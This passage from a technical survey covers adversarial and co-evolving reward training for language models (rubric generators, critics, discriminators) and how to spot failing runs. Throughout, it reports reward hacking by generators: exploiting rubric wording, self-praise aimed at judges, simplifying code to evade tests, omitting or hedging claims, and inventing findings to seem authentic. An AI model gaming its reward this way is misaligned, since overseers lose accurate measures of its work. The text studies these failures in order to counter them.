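Ding and colleagues also used the rubrics to pick the better of two answers in 1,147 comparisons labelled by people. Accuracy was 48.9% with the untrained 4B model's rubrics, 51.9% with the full system's and 50.96% with the self-supervised system's. Guessing would score about 50%, so none of these rubrics is much use as a general measure of quality. The self-supervised rubrics improved most on safety questions, from 28.8% to 53.75%, perhaps because safety carried so much weight in the medical training data.

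Ding and colleagues acknowledge a risk of shared bias. If one base model writes both the answers and the rubrics, a mistaken preference in that model can shape both. Training the two together then can't correct the preference, however long it continues, and may strengthen it. The rubric generator may also drift towards narrow criteria, or the answer generator may learn to exploit patterns in its rubrics.

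### Tying the rubric to a reference answer

A good reference answer can separate a real universal mistake from an impossible demand. Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, score a criterion $c$ by the gap between an expert's answer $a^*$ and the model's answers:

$$\Delta(c) = v(a^*,c) - \text{average of } v(a,c) \text{ over the model's answers}$$

Here $v$ is a judge's estimate of how well an answer meets the criterion. If the expert warns that a very young baby needs urgent care and no model answer does, the gap is 1. If neither the expert nor any model answer can state the baby's temperature, the gap is 0. A reversed criterion gets a negative score. The measure therefore rewards criteria that expose mistakes common to all the model answers, as the zero-sum critic's objective does, but it doesn't reward criteria that are impossible to meet.

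SibylSense improves its rubric writer through the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. It stores criteria with their scores in a memory and adds the best ones from each category to the writer's prompt. Eight expert answers were enough to tune the memory. Once the memory stops improving, Xu and colleagues train an answer model to satisfy the current rubrics, then search for criteria that separate its new answers from the experts'. Criteria that the model has mastered no longer do this, so the search moves to other weaknesses. On medical questions and summaries of government reports, the resulting rubrics produced better generators than static ones did. A criterion can still score well by rewarding a harmless habit of the expert, such as a house style that the model doesn't share.

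For each prompt, *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares only the generator's highest-scoring answer, where reward hacking is most likely to appear, with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. A judge first decides whether the generator's answer meets each criterion in substance, as the reference does, or only exploits the wording. If the judge finds an exploit, it rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that breaks a prohibition gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion. The difference can favour either answer, so the generator doesn't have to imitate GPT-4.1.

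In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The generator returned Python code. The reference made the mistake obvious, and CARE added a rule against programming scripts.

This kind of detection depended on the reference. When the judge had it, leading models agreed with 95.2% of CARE's decisions about exploits and human reviewers agreed with 99.1%. Without it, agreement fell to 65.3% and 67.1% respectively. Without references, the version that only repaired exploits scored 77.4 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, while ordinary static rubrics scored 81.2, so changing a rubric on poor evidence was worse than leaving it alone. A mistaken prohibition is especially harmful because it cancels the whole reward.

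With static rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B-Base's win rate over the GPT-4.1 answers rose until about step 100 of training and then declined. With CARE, it kept rising over the full 300 steps and reached 47%. Li and colleagues judged these comparisons with Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't the training judge. Although CARE updates rubrics at every step, a revised rubric takes effect only when its prompt next comes up, about 94 steps later, so each prompt's rubric went through only a few versions.

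### Human rubrics, frozen copies and cached pairs

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, keep a human-written rubric throughout training and add criteria to it. One of their example rubrics gives nine points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Under this rubric, an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility scores as high as one that doesn't. They also cite self-praise, where the model says that the advice that follows is the most relevant, which often convinces the judge.

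In OnlineRubrics, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to each prompt, each with one answer from the current generator and one from an earlier version of it. The model turns the differences into about eight new criteria, and must base each on something in one of the answers.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric leaves some out, the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion therefore tightens the bound. However, the argument assumes that the new criterion belongs to the true reward and has the right weight, so the error can grow if o3-mini invents a requirement.

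With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding criteria derived from pairs of answers to the human rubrics raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%. Criteria derived from single answers raised it only to 48.1%. After a correction for answer length, the gain from the pair-based criteria was only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the difference.

*EvoRubric* is a different system from EvoRubrics. One model writes eight answers, reads them, and then writes four sets of criteria. A fixed base rubric stays in the reward, and a frozen copy of the initial model rejects criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant. The system also rewards a set of criteria when its scores for the eight answers correlate with the average scores from the other sets. This discourages eccentric criteria, but if all four sets favour long answers, they will agree and all earn the reward.

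The evaluation is more convincing than most in this group because it used three training seeds and a different judge from the one used in training. The Qwen generator was trained with a GPT-OSS judge and evaluated by a Claude model. The 8B model averaged 56.28 over five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, compared with 53.19 for a version whose separate rubric writer was not trained and 52.90 for static rubrics. The 14B model scored 61.13, compared with 59.07 and 59.05 for the same two baselines. Removing the training signal for writing rubrics lowered the model's HealthBench score by 3.55 points, which is decent evidence that the rubric training helps.

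Chen and colleagues have the weakest anchor. Their system, RACE, uses no expert rubrics or reference answers, only a frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge. When a group of answers gets nearly identical scores, RACE measures how much the texts differ. If they are near-copies, it discards the group. If they differ, it blames the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, $a^+$ and $a^-$, for the rubric generator to practise on. With $J$ as the judge's score and $m_{\text{old}}$ as the old difference between the two scores, a new rubric $R$ earns

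$$\frac{J(a^+;R)-J(a^-;R)}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)}, \quad \text{limited to between } -1 \text{ and } 1$$

This teaches the rubric generator to widen the gap between the two answers' scores while keeping the old rubric's ranking. Suppose the old scores were 0.81 and 0.80, but the second answer was better. A new rubric that scores them 0.90 and 0.70 gets the full reward for enlarging the mistake. In an exact tie the order is arbitrary, which adds noise.

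Even so, the rubrics seem to have improved. They averaged 49.2% on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the figures were 65.7% and 63.4%. Updating the generator on every group, including those RACE would discard, lowered the generator's average across eight benchmarks from 73.0 to 70.8.

| System | Who writes the criteria | Does the writer read the answers? | What ties the criteria to quality |
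|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubrics | A trained copy of the base model | No | Expert rubric for each question |
| SibylSense | Frozen model with a memory | While tuning the memory | A few expert answers |
| CARE | Frozen larger model | Yes | GPT-4.1 answer for each prompt |
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini | Yes | Human-written rubric for each prompt |
| EvoRubric | The generator itself | Yes | Fixed base rubric and frozen copy |
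| RACE | The generator itself | No | Frozen judge |

Nobody has compared all six systems under the same conditions, and each paper reports that its own system did best. Results from a rival's reimplementation are weak evidence, as the scores for OnlineRubrics show. When Ding and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics on HealthBench Hard, it scored 8.04 with Qwen3-4B, far below the untrained model, but 37.74 with Qwen3-8B, close to the fixed expert rubrics. In CARE's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, it beat static rubrics on one benchmark and lost to them on another.

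### Judges that learn from reference answers

A developer may have many good answers but no rubric. For this case, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) propose Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL) in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. They train a judge to tell reference answers from generated ones and use its verdict as the generator's only reward. The method is close to the generative adversarial networks introduced in 2014, with language models as both generator and judge.

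Let $D(s,a)$ be the judge's estimate of the probability that answer $a$ to prompt $s$ is a reference. The judge minimises the first expression, and the generator maximises the second:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \text{references}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[D(s,a)\big]$$

The generator trains with GRPO and gets 0 for a badly formatted answer. The judge never sees the generator's reasoning, only the final answer. With equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the best possible judge gives

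$$D(s,a)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of the answer among the references. Take a multiplication problem whose reference is always the right product. If the generator finds the product 25% of the time, the right answer gets $1/1.25 = 0.8$ and a wrong one gets 0. Once the generator is always right, the right answer gets only 0.5, but a wrong one would still get 0. A judge whose accuracy falls to chance may therefore mean that the generator has succeeded.

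Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks with checkable answers and hid the checker from it. The tasks were four-digit multiplication, writing code that combines given numbers to reach a target, and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The table gives success rates, except for the code task, where readable but failing code earned a small partial reward.

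| Method | Multiplication | Number puzzle in code | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the exact checker | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| RAL, judge the size of the generator | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

RAL matched training with the exact reward when the judge was several times larger than the generator, though Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer. One likely reason is that the judge gave higher scores to wrong answers that were closer to the right one, so the generator could still learn from a group of answers that were all wrong. On the molecular tasks, however, simple imitation of the references did far better than any form of reinforcement learning, including RAL.

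Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, apply a similar judge to the steps of a mathematical solution. They cut the solution into slices of roughly 320 tokens, and the judge, which they call a discriminator, marks each slice as sound or unsound. The generator's reward is the average mark plus 1 if the final answer is correct. The discriminator's reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{references}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]+0.5\,A$$

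where $x$ is a slice and $A$ is the agreement between the discriminator's marks and the correctness of the final answer. The agreement term gives the discriminator a link to the truth that RAL's judge lacks, but a rough one. If a solution has ten slices and only the last contains an error, the discriminator gets the most credit for marking all ten as unsound.

| Reward for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 |
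|---|---|
| No further training | 54.0 |
| Final answer only | 56.3 |
| Plus an ordinary fixed critic | 56.7 |
| Plus a fixed discriminator, fine-tuned to mark slices | 58.6 |
| Plus a discriminator trained on agreement only | 59.4 |
| Plus a discriminator trained on references only | 60.2 |
| Plus a discriminator trained on both | 61.3 |

Using a fixed discriminator raised the score by 2.3 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, and training the discriminator added another 2.7. The exam has 30 problems, so 2.7 points is less than one problem, although Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over three training runs and ten tests of each. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method raised the score from 43.7 to 53.7.

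They also trained the generator on the discriminator's marks alone, stopping each solution after three slices. The generator scored 57.7 after 6 hours of this training, compared with 56.3 after 16 hours of training on final answers. They suggest the approach for proofs and other work without a checkable result. A developer would first need to replace the agreement term, which requires known answers.

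### When the judge finds a superficial cue

A judge that separates references from generated answers can use any difference between them, including length. Suppose 90% of the references are short and only 10% of the generated answers are. If the judge has learned only length, it gives a short answer $0.9/(0.9+0.1)=0.9$ and a long one 0.1. The generator soon writes more short answers. When 90% of its answers are short, both lengths get 0.5, and the judge can only separate them from the references by another difference. If the generator then writes only short answers, a short one gets 0.47 and a long one would get 1, so the reward pushes it back towards the references' mixture.

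A frozen judge would keep giving short answers 0.9 and long ones 0.1. Bou and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a generator to write research abstracts. The references were all biomedical, but the generator's prompt didn't mention this. With a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the reward kept rising, but 125 of the 128 final abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With a trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety recovered after an early fall. The two judges were also different models, and only Haiku compared abstracts in pairs, so a frozen copy of the Qwen judge would have been a cleaner control.

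The move from shallow to deeper cues depends on the judge being able to find the deeper ones. On the number puzzle, the generator kept improving with larger judges, while smaller ones stopped helping or made it worse. A judge can also become too good too early and give every answer a reward near 0. Bou and colleagues therefore skip most of the judge's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75%. In their hardest experiment, they also mixed old answers into the judge's training so that it would still recognise tricks the generator had dropped.

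Superficial cues can also affect what the generator learns. Liu and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell Gemini's style of reasoning from DeepSeek's, and used it to train a generator that never saw Gemini's solutions. Human experts could tell the generator's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% afterwards. This helps a developer who wants to copy a style, but it also means that a discriminator can penalise a correct step for being written differently from the references. Liu and colleagues also warn that the discriminator could become too generous, and the generator could learn to write plausible but shallow steps.

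RAL's most realistic test was writing abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants from their titles alone. A 32-billion-parameter generator trained against a 235-billion-parameter judge. Evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. People with biomedical training picked wrongly 55% of the time, about what guessing would give, up from 44% before the generator was trained. They picked wrongly 21% to 37% of the time for abstracts from three leading models, which had not trained on the references. Five language-model judges picked wrongly less often than people did, at 35%, up from at most 4%.

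Bou and colleagues observed that the later abstracts argued more coherently, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings. But the generator was given only a title, so it must have invented the findings. Real grant abstracts report preliminary findings, so inventing some made the text look more authentic, and the judge had no evidence to check them against. Bou and colleagues propose giving both models the actual research results as a next step.

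## Recognising a training run that is failing

A developer who trains two models against each other can't judge the run by their rewards alone, because the generator's reward rises both when its answers improve and when the critic gets worse. Most of the other useful measurements come from verdicts the validator has already given. Nobody has established thresholds for these measurements, so the table gives only the direction of change to look for.

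| Measurement | In a healthy run | Bad reading and likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Critic success rate (share of objections that the validator confirms) | Well above what random checks would find | Near the random rate: the generator has learned to avoid this critic. Near 100%: the critic is too strong, or the validator raises false alarms |
| Share of invalid objections | Low after the first rounds | Rising: the critic can't find real errors |
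| Variety of objections | Several kinds, shifting over time | One kind, with a falling success rate: the critic is out of date |
| Answer length | Roughly steady | Falling: omission. Rising: padding |
| Correct and incorrect claims per answer | Incorrect claims fall, correct ones hold or rise | Both fall: the generator says less |
| Score from a checker not used in training | Rises along with the training score | Only the training score rises: reward hacking |

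### Reading the measurements

A critic's success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 18% of a generator's claims are false, a critic that picks claims at random succeeds 18% of the time. Checking 300 random claims per round would estimate this baseline to within about four points and add only 6% to the 4,800 checks in a round of RLAC's biography training. For code, testing random valid inputs can provide the baseline. A falling success rate is a good sign if the baseline falls with it, but a bad sign if the critic loses its lead over the baseline.

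Invalid objections need a separate count because RLAC's critic training treats them the same as objections that the answer satisfies. Once the critic can no longer find errors, training gives it no reason to avoid invalid objections. It may then write more of them, though this is a conjecture because Wu and colleagues don't report how many objections were invalid. Adding training pairs in which a valid objection is preferred to an invalid one might prevent this.

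A developer can measure the variety of the critic's objections by sorting them into kinds, such as dates, places and awards. If $p_k$ is the share of objections of kind $k$, the effective number of kinds is $1/\sum_k p_k^2$. Five equally common kinds give 5. If 90% of objections concern dates and four other kinds share the rest equally, the result is about 1.2.

The held-out score takes the most work to measure. Checking every claim in 50 eight-sentence biographies takes about 1,500 lookups, nearly a third as many as a training round, so a developer might do it only every fourth round. With that many claims, a change of 0.02 in the score can easily be noise.

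Someone should also read the answers, because a failure can take a form that no standard measurement covers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examined 256 outputs per checkpoint from a run whose accuracy was declining. The average number of times an output stated its answer had risen from 1.8 to 68, and the share of outputs that never finished their reasoning had risen from 25% to 91%. Across checkpoints, the number of restatements correlated with held-out accuracy at −0.87, compared with −0.51 for length. Word-for-word repetition stayed at about 1%, so an ordinary repetition filter would have missed the problem.

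### What happened when RLAC's critic stayed frozen

Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with a version that uses a static critic, whose weights stay frozen while the generator trains. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-4B:

| | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Claims per sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.62 | 12.08 | 4.0 | 0.619 |
| Static critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 2.7 | 0.825 |
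| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 3.3 | 0.817 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the static critic inflated precision without a genuine factual improvement, because its generator made fewer claims. The generator ended with fewer correct claims than before training, even though the number of sentences was fixed, because each sentence contained fewer claims.

Still, the texts produced with the static critic were slightly more precise. Random omission can't explain this, since it would have left the FActScore at about 0.619. The generator made 8.3 fewer false claims per text and only 1.9 fewer correct ones. Accuracy improved with some loss of content, so the conclusion seems too harsh.

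The two critics are effectively tied on precision. Their FActScores differ by 0.008, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.016 in RLAC's score across three training seeds. The difference in correct claims is much clearer, at 3.8 per text against a standard deviation of 0.31, although Wu and colleagues report only one run with the static critic. The trained critic's texts have about 3.6 more correct claims than the static critic's for each additional false one. That is probably a good trade for a biography, but perhaps not for medical advice.

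The success rates are stronger evidence against the static critic. The validator came to reject only about 19% of the claims that the static critic disputed, compared with about 40% for the trained critic. About 18% of the claims in each set of texts were false, so the static critic had become little better than random choice, while the trained one was still about twice as good. This comparison is rough, because the claim counts come from test topics and the success rates probably come from training topics, but it supports the explanation that the generator had learned to evade the static critic's fixed patterns. If the generator had instead become more accurate on all kinds of claims, the static critic should have kept some of its advantage over random choice.

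On code, the share of the static critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within a few rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. If each figure covers a full round of about 32,000 tests, sampling noise can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues also found that the static critic's tests had become minor variations of earlier ones, and that the generator avoided detection by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

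The benchmark scores are less convincing. HumanEval rose from 91.5 to 92.1 with the static critic and to 93.3 with the trained one, gains of one and three problems out of 164. RLAC's run with a trained critic and GPT-4o's reference solutions also ended at 92.1.

*Prompt Codebooks* (2026) reports a larger benefit from training the critic, but in a different setting, where the system learns instructions for a model instead of fine-tuning it. Accuracy over six benchmarks averaged 49.4% with a trained critic and 45.0% with a frozen copy.

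### A fall at the start

RLAC's FActScore dipped early in training, from 0.653 to 0.641, before eventually reaching 0.889. Wu and colleagues attribute the dip to the critic being undertrained at that stage. If a critic mostly disputes true claims, a biography with errors can pass as easily as an accurate one, so many of the generator's training pairs rank two texts arbitrarily. Training on such pairs changes the generator without making it more accurate.

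The dip was no larger than the 0.012 that the 4B model lost over a whole run on random verdicts. It is also about one standard error for a score based on 50 biographies, so it may have been noise.

The critic's record is the best way to tell a temporary dip from a failure. If Wu and colleagues are right, the critic's lead over random checks should grow during the dip, and FActScore should recover soon afterwards. If the critic still does no better than random checks after several rounds, waiting is unlikely to help. The developer should then check some of the validator's verdicts by hand, since a critic can't learn from wrong ones. A steady loss of correct claims is another reason to stop the run.

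Training the critic alone for a few rounds before the generator starts might avoid the dip. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) suggests pretraining the critic for a related system but doesn't test it.

### A critic that repeats itself

If a generator keeps inventing awards, the critic should keep disputing them. Repeating the same kind of objection is a fault only when it has stopped succeeding, as happened with the static critic's code tests. Training normally corrects this because the failed objections become rejected examples, but only if the critic sometimes tries a different objection that succeeds.

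The number of criteria in a rubric is a poor guide to their variety. In EvoLM, a rubric generator put 0.80 of the weight for a mathematics question on one criterion that contained the expected answer. Li and colleagues regard this as a sensible strategy, and it is if the expected answer is right, but otherwise most of the reward goes to answers with the same mistake. For a question about emotional support, four generic criteria became three more detailed ones, with little or no loss of variety.

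A critic can also end up proposing only criteria that every answer meets. In the CURE paper, Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding a test only for accepting correct programs encourages trivial tests. In Code-A1, tests became trivial when the test writer was rewarded only for validity, and the code writer's reward rose as a result. This failure is less likely in RLAC, whose critic earns nothing for a criterion that the answer satisfies.

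The remedies for repetitive criteria are fairly simple. The rubric writer in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) has instructions to keep only one of two criteria that check the same thing. *EvoRubric* keeps a memory of earlier criteria to steer its rubric writer towards new ones. In RLAC, a developer could sample more randomly from the critic when variety falls.

### A generator that says less

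The way training pairs are chosen can teach a model to omit claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* points out that more factual answers tend to be shorter, because they leave out false statements. The preferred answers in DPO pairs are then shorter on average, so the model learns to be brief as well as accurate. RLAC's pairs probably have the same bias, since a text with fewer claims gives the critic fewer errors to find. Tracking the average difference in length between preferred and rejected answers should therefore reveal the bias before the generator's own answers shrink.

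The paper addressed this by pairing only answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. Before this step, fine-tuning on the most precise sampled answers had raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. After DPO with length-matched pairs, precision reached 67.8% and supported claims rose to 25.7. However, a judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, so matching lengths did not preserve overall quality.

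Claim counts can't detect this second problem. In an early experiment, a model answered a question about Leon Wildes by calling him an immigration attorney and adding that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The same paper compared several rewards for online training:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against the original model |
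|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for precision and detail scores best on both factual measures but has the lowest win rate, because the model added true statements with little connection to the question. A developer should therefore also have a judge compare the generator's answers with the original model's. The win rates in the table come from GPT-4o, not the much smaller Llama model used as the judge in training, so they are less likely to reflect the training judge's biases. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* similarly reports recall of relevant facts and a judge's win rate alongside the share of supported claims.

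Hedging is harder to count. A vague sentence, such as one calling somebody an influential figure, contains almost nothing the critic could refute with a lookup. If the model is hedging, claims per hundred words will probably fall while length holds steady. Nobody has documented hedging in an RLAC run, though the static critic's sparser sentences might include some. A separate reward for covering a checklist of facts would be a sensible remedy, because vague sentences wouldn't earn that reward.

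### Two models going in circles

The generator and critic can also cycle. If the critic loses the ability to detect an old exploit, the generator can return to it, and both models keep changing without lasting progress.

Cai and colleagues documented a failing run in RARO, a method that learns from expert answers without a validator. One model acts as both generator and critic. As the critic, it compares an expert's answer with a generated one and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. To stop the critic from forgetting, half of its training examples use answers from earlier in the run. When they removed these old answers, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. Eventually the critic declared a tie every time, and the generator stopped learning.

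The rewards help explain this ending. In the mathematics experiments, the critic received 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the generated one and 0.55 for a tie. Declaring a tie therefore gave it a higher expected reward whenever it was less than 55% sure which answer was the expert's. A generated answer received 0.6 for a tie, so once every comparison was a tie, all the answers to a question had the same reward and GRPO had no differences to learn from. Frequent ties were not a problem in themselves, since the critic in the stable version declared one about 70% of the time.

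Swings in the rewards don't prove that a run is failing. When RARO trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write poetry, the rewards and the validation score oscillated, but the validation score still rose overall. GPT-5 preferred the final model's poems to expert-written poems 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a model fine-tuned on the experts' poems. A developer should therefore compare successive peaks and troughs in the validation score before stopping a run. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) also found that a changing discriminator destabilised training, and it tracks the adversarial reward as an average over the last three updates.

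A control run without the critic can show whether the critic caused a decline in performance. On a number puzzle, RARO reached 54.4% accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 49.7% with a 3-billion-parameter one, whose performance fell during training. Accuracy under ordinary training with an exact checker declined in the same way, from 57.7% to 53.5%, so the critic was probably not the cause.

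Code-A1's store of past failures is a more direct way to detect cycling. Wang and colleagues plot how many tests enter the store at each step and how many leave because the code writer now passes them. In their run, the two curves converged. Tests that leave the store and later return would be a clear sign of cycling. Coding scores were lower without the store, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model reintroducing old bugs.

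RLAC has no store of old critics, and Wu and colleagues report no cycling, but their runs lasted at most 16 rounds. A developer planning a longer run could save the critic every few rounds and test new generators against the saved critics. Suppose the round-6 generator passes 80% of the round-4 critic's checks, but the round-12 generator passes only 50% of them. The later generator has probably brought back old mistakes, even if it does well against the latest critic. The simplest remedy is to mix preference pairs from earlier critics into each round's training. DPO can reuse stored pairs, so this needs no new checks.

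### When almost nothing passes

If the critic defeats every answer, the generator has no successes to learn from. Code-A1 warns of this, but no published RLAC run has reached that point.

Related systems have mostly had the opposite problem. In Chen and colleagues' work, for example, RACE's criteria became too easy. Cai and colleagues weighted the critic's loss eight times as heavily as the generator's in one of their mathematics experiments, which suggests they weren't trying to hold the critic back.

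If a run reaches this state, the developer should first check a sample of the confirmed failures by hand, because validator false alarms or a requirement that no answer can meet would look the same as real failures in the success rate. If the failures are real, pausing the critic's training or sampling more answers per prompt may help. A developer can also limit the critic in advance. In TraceForge, Wang stopped the critic's initial training once it gave a real reasoning trace a probability at least 0.2 higher than an imitation, instead of making that gap as large as possible.
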